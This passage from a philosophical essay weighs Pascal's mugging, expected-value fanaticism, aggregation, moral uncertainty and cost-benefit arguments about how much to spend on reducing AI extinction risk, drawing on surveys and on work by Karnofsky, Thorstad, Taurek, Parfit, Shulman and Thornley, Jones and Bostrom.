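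**Putting an upper limit on value** gives a reason to turn the devil down at some point, because more years eventually add almost nothing. It also leads to extreme caution. If 10^10 happy years come close to the limit, a coin toss between 10^10 happy years and an hour of misery can be better than one between 10^80 happy years and an hour and one second of misery. The value of helping people now may also depend on how many good lives there have been in distant galaxies, since those lives may already have brought the total close to the limit.

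**Ignoring tiny probabilities** requires a threshold. A chance of creating 10^80 lives that falls just below the threshold counts for no more than a chance of creating one life that falls just above it. A crude version of the rule also depends on how finely we describe outcomes, because any likely event can be split into many specific outcomes, each with a negligible probability.

**Giving up transitivity** means accepting that each ticket is better than the one before while denying that the last is better than the first. A person who also prefers the first ticket to the last can pay a small fee to swap back, then start the series again. Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave discussion of this option to others.

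The absurdity of paying the mugger is not enough to refute multiplying stakes by probabilities, because every way of avoiding that conclusion has serious drawbacks. But defenders of multiplication can't assume that anyone who resists it has failed to grasp the numbers, since someone who thinks value has a limit may understand 10^16 future lives perfectly well.

### Is the chance of an AI catastrophe tiny?

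Many people who worry about AI say that Pascal's mugger is irrelevant to their case, because they think the danger is substantial. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the question's wording, the median respondent gave a 5 or 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

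*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a newer survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts from May and June 2026 of the chance of a lesser disaster, in which AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts' answers depended on whether AI in 2030 remained a capable assistant or could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. Another project, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The sceptics were mainly superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting events.

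| Who | Outcome | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% or 10% | Grace and colleagues |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | Grace and colleagues |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | Grace and colleagues |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
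| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Concerned participants | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% | *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* |
| Sceptical participants | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* |

Even the lowest of these figures, about 1 in 800, is far above Pascal's 1 in 10 quadrillion. They are still unreliable, because AI researchers are not experts in forecasting and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. Estimates also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages, but about 750,000 times lower when they answered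 in odds of one in some number.

Even when the total risk is large, one person may have only a small chance of preventing it. Suppose a research programme would cut the risk by one percentage point, and one donor supplies a hundred-thousandth of what it needs. If each contribution counts equally, that donor lowers the risk by 1 in 10 million. The argument then seems Pascalian again, even though the catastrophe itself is not improbable.

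The statistician Andrew Gelman and two colleagues put the average American's chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election at about 1 in 60 million, yet few people think voting is therefore like paying the mugger. Many small contributions can together produce a result that none would produce alone. Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* argues that even people who ignore small probabilities can still accept longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority.

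But the comparison works only if the collective effort is likely to help. An election has known rules, and polls show roughly how close it is. A donor to AI safety has to guess how much a research programme reduces the risk, and whether it might increase it by helping developers build powerful systems sooner. Without some check on these guesses, almost any request could be justified by its possible effect on the far future. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks only for a pint in a pub, and appeals to the remote but realistic chance that an everyday act will affect humanity's future.

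### When a large estimate is weak evidence

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed such a check in August 2011, in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*. He argued that donors should combine an estimate of how much good a project does with a prior, meaning what they would expect of such a project before seeing the estimate. The more error the estimate is likely to contain, he argued, the less weight they should give it.

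Suppose the prior is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an estimate x has a normally distributed error with standard deviation e, the best revised estimate is

x ÷ (1 + e²).

An estimate of 100 with an error of 100 becomes 100 ÷ 10,001, or about 0.01. An estimate of 10 with an error of 10 becomes about 0.1. So when the error grows along with the estimate, a bigger estimate counts for less, and the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

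The result depends heavily on the assumption that the prior is a bell curve. On this prior, a true value of 100 is 100 standard deviations from the mean and so practically impossible. Critics replied that the value of projects has a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme cases are rare, but less rare than a bell curve implies. The table compares Karnofsky's prior with one fat-tailed alternative, a Cauchy distribution centred on 0 with half its probability between −1 and 1.

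| Estimate | Error | Revised estimate, normal prior | Revised estimate, fat-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.99 | 98 |

With the fat-tailed prior, the vague estimate of 100 still shrinks by 99 per cent, but it ends up nearly a hundred times as large as it does with the normal prior. The difference is bigger in the bottom row, where the error is only 10. Someone with the fat-tailed prior almost believes the estimate, while someone with the normal prior still dismisses it.

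There is evidence for fat tails among ordinary charitable projects. The philosopher Toby Ord compared 108 health programmes and found that, on published estimates, the best did about 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one. But published estimates can be badly wrong. A month after Karnofsky's post, GiveWell reported that errors in a standard reference work had made one treatment for intestinal worms look almost 100 times as cost-effective as it was. The best reply to Karnofsky is therefore to make the estimates more accurate, and appealing to the size of the future does not do that.

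In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that he had changed his mind about the importance of AI, and Open Philanthropy, the funder he then led, made it a major focus. He joined the AI developer Anthropic in 2025. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the probability of "doom" as 50 per cent, but its list is second-hand and the people quoted in it use the word for different outcomes. His change of mind is compatible with his 2011 argument, which allows good evidence to overcome a sceptical prior, and it shows that he didn't regard the adjustment as a permanent reason to ignore AI.

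### How long would the rescued future last?

Thorstad's objection concerns the size of the stakes. In *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022), he asks how much reducing this century's risk is worth if later centuries are dangerous too. Suppose that every century carries the same extinction risk, r, and that each century humanity survives is worth v.

Let S be the value of surviving this century, including everything that may follow. Survival secures v now and a chance of 1 − r of getting through the next century, at which point humanity is in the same position again. So S = v + (1 − r)S, which gives S = v ÷ r. Now cut this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of survival rises by f × r, and the gain is

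f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v.

The gain from a given proportional cut in risk does not depend on r, the level of risk. If r is 20 per cent, cutting it by a tenth adds two percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth 5v, a gain of 0.1v. If r is 1 per cent, the same proportional cut adds only a tenth of a point, but the future is worth 100v, so the gain is again 0.1v. In Thorstad's model, a higher risk shortens the future by exactly enough to cancel the benefit of the larger reduction in risk. It is therefore no reason to value safety work more, though people who think the danger is very high often treat it as one.

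A tenth of a century of human life is very valuable, but not astronomically so. Most defenders recover astronomical value by assuming what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, in which the danger is high now but will be very low if humanity gets through it. With a risk of 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one, survival is worth v ÷ 0.001, or 1,000v. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, is then worth 0.02 × 1,000v, or 20v, which is 200 times as much as before. The same method gives the other rows of the table.

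| Risk of extinction per century | Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth |
|---|---|
| 20% for ever | 0.1v |
| 20% now, then 1% | 2v |
| 20% now, then 0.1% | 20v |
| 20% for ten centuries, then 0.1% | 2.8v |
| 20% for twenty centuries, then 0.1% | 0.4v |

So the risk has to fall steeply and soon. The risk from natural hazards is probably low enough, since our species has survived them for about 3,000 centuries. But human technology would also have to add almost no risk for a very long time, and Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting this. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but a developer who takes a risk with everyone's lives bears only a small part of the potential harm. Settlements on other planets might survive a pandemic on Earth, but a hostile AI could follow people there.

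Advanced AI could bring about a steep fall in risk more directly. If developers permanently solved the problem of controlling such systems, the systems might then protect humanity from other dangers. Supporting this claim would require evidence that control methods will keep working as AI becomes more capable, and that institutions can stop every group from building something dangerous. Evidence that defences against engineered diseases are improving faster than the means of making them would also help. Surveys that put the risk this century at 5 or 10 per cent don't provide evidence on any of these points.

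In his later paper on the moral mathematics of existential risk, Thorstad applies similar reasoning to Bostrom's estimate of 100 million lives saved. Bostrom assumes a future of a billion years, or 10 million centuries. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep its average risk below about two in a million per century. A seemingly tiny cut in the total risk over that period therefore assumes extraordinary safety in each century. Thorstad adds that the population may never grow to fill the space available.

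The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies that people don't need to be confident of a safe future, as long as they can't rule it out. The figures above support this. Someone who gives a 5 per cent chance to the scenario worth 20v, and otherwise expects constant risk, should value the cut at about 1.1v, eleven times the constant-risk figure. A 5 per cent chance is not Pascalian. But the reply also works for far smaller probabilities, provided that the safe future is long enough. If safety would last for Bostrom's 10 million centuries, cutting today's risk by a tenth would be worth 200,000v, and a one-in-a-million chance of that is worth 0.2v. Someone persuaded by that figure is accepting the mugger's reasoning.

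## Should numbers decide, and does the case for reducing AI risk need astronomical ones?

Multiplying lives makes sense only if the value of saving them adds up across people, which Taurek (1977) denied in *Should the Numbers Count?*. He imagines owning a small supply of a drug that six dying strangers need. One of them needs all of it, and the other five need only a fifth each. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six an even chance. He would do the same if the choice were between fifty people and one.

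Taurek's reason is that a loss is always a loss to somebody. When five people die, each loses one life and nobody loses five, just as minor headaches in fifty people don't give anyone a migraine. He would save five objects from a fire rather than a sixth worth as much as each of them, because their value to him adds up, but he cares about people because of what their lives mean to them. He also asks how anyone could persuade the one, whom he calls David, to give up the drug if David owned it. If told that five deaths would be worse than his, David could fairly ask, "Worse for whom?" Taurek thinks that if David may keep the drug, another owner may give it to him.

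Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, rejects that last step. Even if I may save my own arm rather than a stranger's life, it doesn't follow that a bystander with nothing to lose may save my arm and let the stranger die, because permission to favour oneself covers only oneself. Parfit also thinks that pains can be added up. Fifty headaches over a lifetime can be worse than one migraine, although the sufferer never feels all fifty at once. If pains felt at different times can be added, so can pains felt by different people. Parfit thinks equal concern requires saving the larger group rather than tossing a coin: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

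This shows that it makes sense to add up suffering, but not that the total should always decide what to do. Parfit himself allows that someone could think many small harms add up to a worse outcome than one great harm, and still prevent the great one.

### Which harms can outweigh a death?

Many philosophers take a middle position called partial or limited aggregation. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014) defends the common judgement that we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death, but should save one from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. *On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin 2017) sets out the procedure. Each person has a claim to help, which is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. We discard any claim that is too weak compared with the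 strongest claim competing with it, then add up the rest and help the group whose claims have the greatest total.

Someone who accepts partial aggregation and would let a billion people have headaches to save one life is indifferent to the number on moral grounds, not because they fail to grasp how many a billion is. But partial aggregation doesn't excuse people who value 4,500 lives less when the refugee camp is bigger, because it counts every death against every other death.

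The procedure has trouble with mixed groups. Suppose that we should save ten people from severe impairment rather than one from death, and that mild impairments count against severe ones but not against a death. Now add ten people facing mild impairment to each side. On one reading of the rule, those who join the dying person count, because the most serious harm on the other side is a severe impairment, while those who join the other group don't, because they are up against a death. Adding the same harms to both sides could therefore reverse the choice. Tomlin regards such results as damaging. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, defends the view against a similar objection by Joe Horton.

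The deaths of everyone alive would still matter greatly. A claim to be saved from death is about the strongest a person can have, so partial aggregation gives full weight to the difference between one death and 8 billion. Taurek can't call 8 billion deaths worse by adding them up. But he was discussing choices in which some people must die for others to live, and he set aside cases where the groups overlap. Preventing an AI catastrophe would save both David and the other five. It mostly costs money, and even someone who refuses to add up losses can accept that David's death is a greater loss to him than a tax bill is to anyone else.

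Risk makes it harder to compare people's claims to be saved. A programme that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 1,000 gives each living person only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being saved by it. If a person's claim weakens in proportion to that chance, a patient certain to die without treatment has a far stronger claim, and all 8 billion weaker claims may not count against it. Francis thinks this gives too much priority to victims we can identify, and argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to a great many people instead of certain harm to a few. The alternative is to judge claims by what would actually happen to people, but Steuwer says nobody has yet produced a well-defined version of that approach.

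The claims of people in the far future are weaker still. Curran, in *Longtermism and aggregation*, argues that efforts to improve the far future conflict with plausible doubts about whether many weak claims can add up to outweigh strong ones. Each future person has only a very weak claim on us, because we are so unsure of making a difference to that particular person. If weak claims can't add up in this way, it doesn't matter that there are 10^16 of them.

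### People who never exist

Other people accept adding up lives but disagree about whose lives to count. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. On this view, extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but those who would have been born later lose nothing because they never exist.

This reduces the value of Bostrom's tiny cut in risk from 100 million lives to 80. But living people also want their children to flourish and their societies to continue, and a person-affecting view can count it as a loss to them if those wishes are frustrated.

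The view has troubling implications. If never existing can't be bad for someone, it is hard to see how it could be good for them either. A strict version would then give us no reason, for the child's sake, to avoid conceiving a child whose whole life would be agony. Parfit raised a related problem about policies that change who is born. Suppose we exhaust the world's resources and leave the people of 2200 poorer. If a more careful policy would have led different couples to meet, those particular people would never have lived, so our carelessness hasn't made them worse off.

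### Acting without knowing which theory is right

Someone who finds these arguments evenly balanced may not be sure of any moral theory. A common proposal for acting under moral uncertainty is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which treats moral theories much as expected value treats possible outcomes. You multiply the value each theory assigns to an option by your credence in that theory (how likely you think it is to be true), then add up the results.

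Suppose you are 99 per cent confident that only the 8 billion people now alive count, and 1 per cent confident that 10^16 future lives also count. You can either rescue a million people for certain or fund a programme that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million.

| Value in lives | Safety programme | Certain rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Only living people count (99%) | 8,000 | 1 million |
| Future lives count too (1%) | 10 billion | 1 million |
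| Weighted by credence | about 100 million | 1 million |

The rule favours the programme by 100 to 1, even though you are almost sure of a theory on which the rescue is 125 times better. It would favour the rescue only if your credence in the astronomical theory fell below about 1 in 10,000. This is another form of fanaticism, driven by an unlikely moral theory rather than an unlikely outcome.

The calculation assumes that both theories measure value on the same scale. Marginal Revolution's *The difficulty of cross-theoretical aggregation* (2015) discusses a warning from William MacAskill's doctoral dissertation that different moral theories may not. If you give 7 per cent credence to a Kantian theory that forbids lying absolutely, there is no obvious number for how bad a lie is compared with a loss of happiness under utilitarianism. The objection has less force in the example above, since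 both theories value saving a living person, which can serve as a common unit. But a defender of the person-affecting theory could still say that saving someone who exists matters far more than the rival theory allows.

**Variance normalisation** rescales the theories so that each one's values have the same spread across the options. With only two options, each theory then has the same amount at stake, and the rescue wins by 99 to 1. But the result depends on which options are on the list. Adding a third that nobody would choose, which kills a billion people without affecting the risk of extinction, stretches the scale of the theory that counts only the living, so the gap between the programme and the rescue becomes tiny on that scale. By my calculation, with the three options weighted equally, the programme wins by about ten to one. Defenders can avoid this by using every possible option,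 but then someone has to say what those are and how to weight them.

**A moral parliament** is an imagined assembly in which each theory has delegates in proportion to your credence in it. The astronomical theory gets one delegate in a hundred and loses a straight vote. If delegates can bargain, that delegate might give up its vote on everything else in return for some spending on extinction risk. The theory then has some influence without controlling the outcome. But the outcome depends on the bargaining rules, and nobody has settled what they should be.

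**Dividing resources among worldviews** is simpler. Out of $1 billion, $10 million goes to the safety programme and $990 million to rescues. This limits the astronomical theory's influence most reliably, but the shares are a matter of judgement, and some decisions can't be divided, such as whether a government should allow a dangerous AI system. All three methods also prevent a theory from gaining influence in proportion to the stakes it implies, which could be a very serious mistake if the astronomical theory is true.

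### A case that counts only the living

We may not need to settle any of this to decide whether to spend more on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending. US agencies use this kind of analysis to judge road and pollution rules, and it relies on the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now sets the value at $14.2 million for 2025.

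The simplest version of the argument counts only the people in the United States, about 340 million. A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk that they all die saves 340,000 lives in expectation. That is worth $3.4 trillion at $10 million per life, or $4.8 trillion at the current official value of a life.

Shulman and Thornley make more cautious assumptions. They assume that a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion over ten years, would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion of the world's roughly 9 billion people, so the measures would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the low end of the official range they use, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces this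 to $646 billion. About four-fifths of that benefit goes to Americans already alive, and their share alone is more than the measures cost.

The result doesn't really depend on adding up benefits to different people either. If we divide both totals by 330 million, each American pays about $1,200 for protection worth about $1,960. Taurek's David could accept that for his own sake, although real taxpayers differ in how much they pay and how much they would give for safety.

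Shulman and Thornley think governments should not base policy on astronomical stakes, because they would have to cut pensions and medical care for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They also expect the extra spending to achieve little, since governments using cost-benefit analysis would already fund the best measures. They would instead account for concern for future generations by how much citizens are willing to pay to act on it. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation.

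### Does the money buy safety?

The probability matters more in this argument than in the astronomical one, because this argument doesn't rely on a vast future to make up for a tiny chance. Shulman and Thornley rely mainly on Ord's estimates, which include a 10 per cent existential risk from AI over a century. The sceptics in the forecasting project described earlier put the risk at 0.12 per cent by 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 0.016 per cent a decade, so no AI programme could cut it by 0.1 percentage points. But AI safety accounts for at most $10 billion of the $400 billion. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious values, that part pays for itself if it lowers the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, roughly a tenth of the sceptics' figure for a decade.

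Nobody has shown that $10 billion would do even that. Shulman and Thornley ask us to imagine a huge number of worlds that match our evidence about this one, and say that the whole set of measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but their estimate rests on judgement rather than measurement.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) compares the risk from AI with the pandemic. The United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to limit a mortality risk of around 0.3 per cent, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. His main scenario assumes a 1 per cent chance of extinction in ten years' time and that spending can remove at most half of that risk. Without counting future generations, the best policy in his model is to spend 15.8 per cent of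 GDP a year. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1 per cent, but it is zero in a third of them.

These percentages are hard to reconcile with Jones's valuation. In the March 2025 version, he values removing the avoidable half of the risk at about 60 per cent of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8 per cent a year for ten years costs 158 per cent of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that half. The model appears to include the cost of only one year's spending when it should include all ten. If I include all ten, the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend in his main scenario is zero.

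That doesn't undermine the case for a modest programme, because Jones assumes that even an entire year's GDP would remove only half of the avoidable risk. Shulman and Thornley put current spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year, and the next few billion dollars could well do far more than his formula implies. His simpler calculation also remains valid as an upper limit. At $10 million a life, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, or roughly 5 or 6 per cent of GDP a year for two decades.

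### The price of waiting

Reducing risk by delaying AI is a different matter from paying for research, because people who are alive now may die while they wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only existing people and compares never building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, with launching it at once. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it, and that its medical advances would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives the longer expected life when

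(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent.

Nearly all of that tolerance comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent. Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. When he allows for this, and for safety improving over time, waiting is often best, though usually for months or a few years. Jones's results on the trade-off between growth and extinction depend just as much on attitudes to risk. According to slides by Jones (2025), people with one standard attitude to risk would accept a 33 per cent chance of extinction in return for very fast growth, while more cautious people would accept 2 per cent at most. If AI also halved death rates, even the more cautious people would accept about 25 per cent.

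About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is nearly 0.8 per cent of everyone alive. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths from the day of its launch, delaying it by a year would save lives on balance only if the delay lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. A smaller reduction would be enough if cures took decades to arrive or if AI prevented only some of the deaths. If the calculation also includes 10^16 future lives, a reduction of less than a millionth of a percentage point would be enough. Astronomical numbers therefore greatly affect how long to delay AI, but they matter much less to whether a few billion dollars of safety research is worthwhile.

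### Scope insensitivity at 8 billion

No one's feelings can scale to anything near eight billion deaths, so Yudkowsky's advice to calculate applies even if we count only people alive today. Governments calculate this way when they multiply expected deaths by the value of a statistical life.

But that value comes from people's own choices, which scope insensitivity can also distort. The answers in the drinking-water survey imply values of a life that differ by a factor of about 150, depending on the size of the risk. US agencies avoid part of this problem by relying mainly on the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. But studies of that pay concern small everyday risks, and nobody knows how well they carry over to a disaster that would also kill the worker's family and everyone else.

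People can see a reason to act without imagining billions of deaths. Shulman and Thornley estimate that the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in a nuclear war, pandemic or AI disaster over the next decade, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. A voter who accepts that estimate can worry about their own death alone. But a cut of 0.1 percentage points in that risk still sounds trivial to anyone who judges by proportions, as people did with the refugee camp, even though it would save 340,000 American lives.
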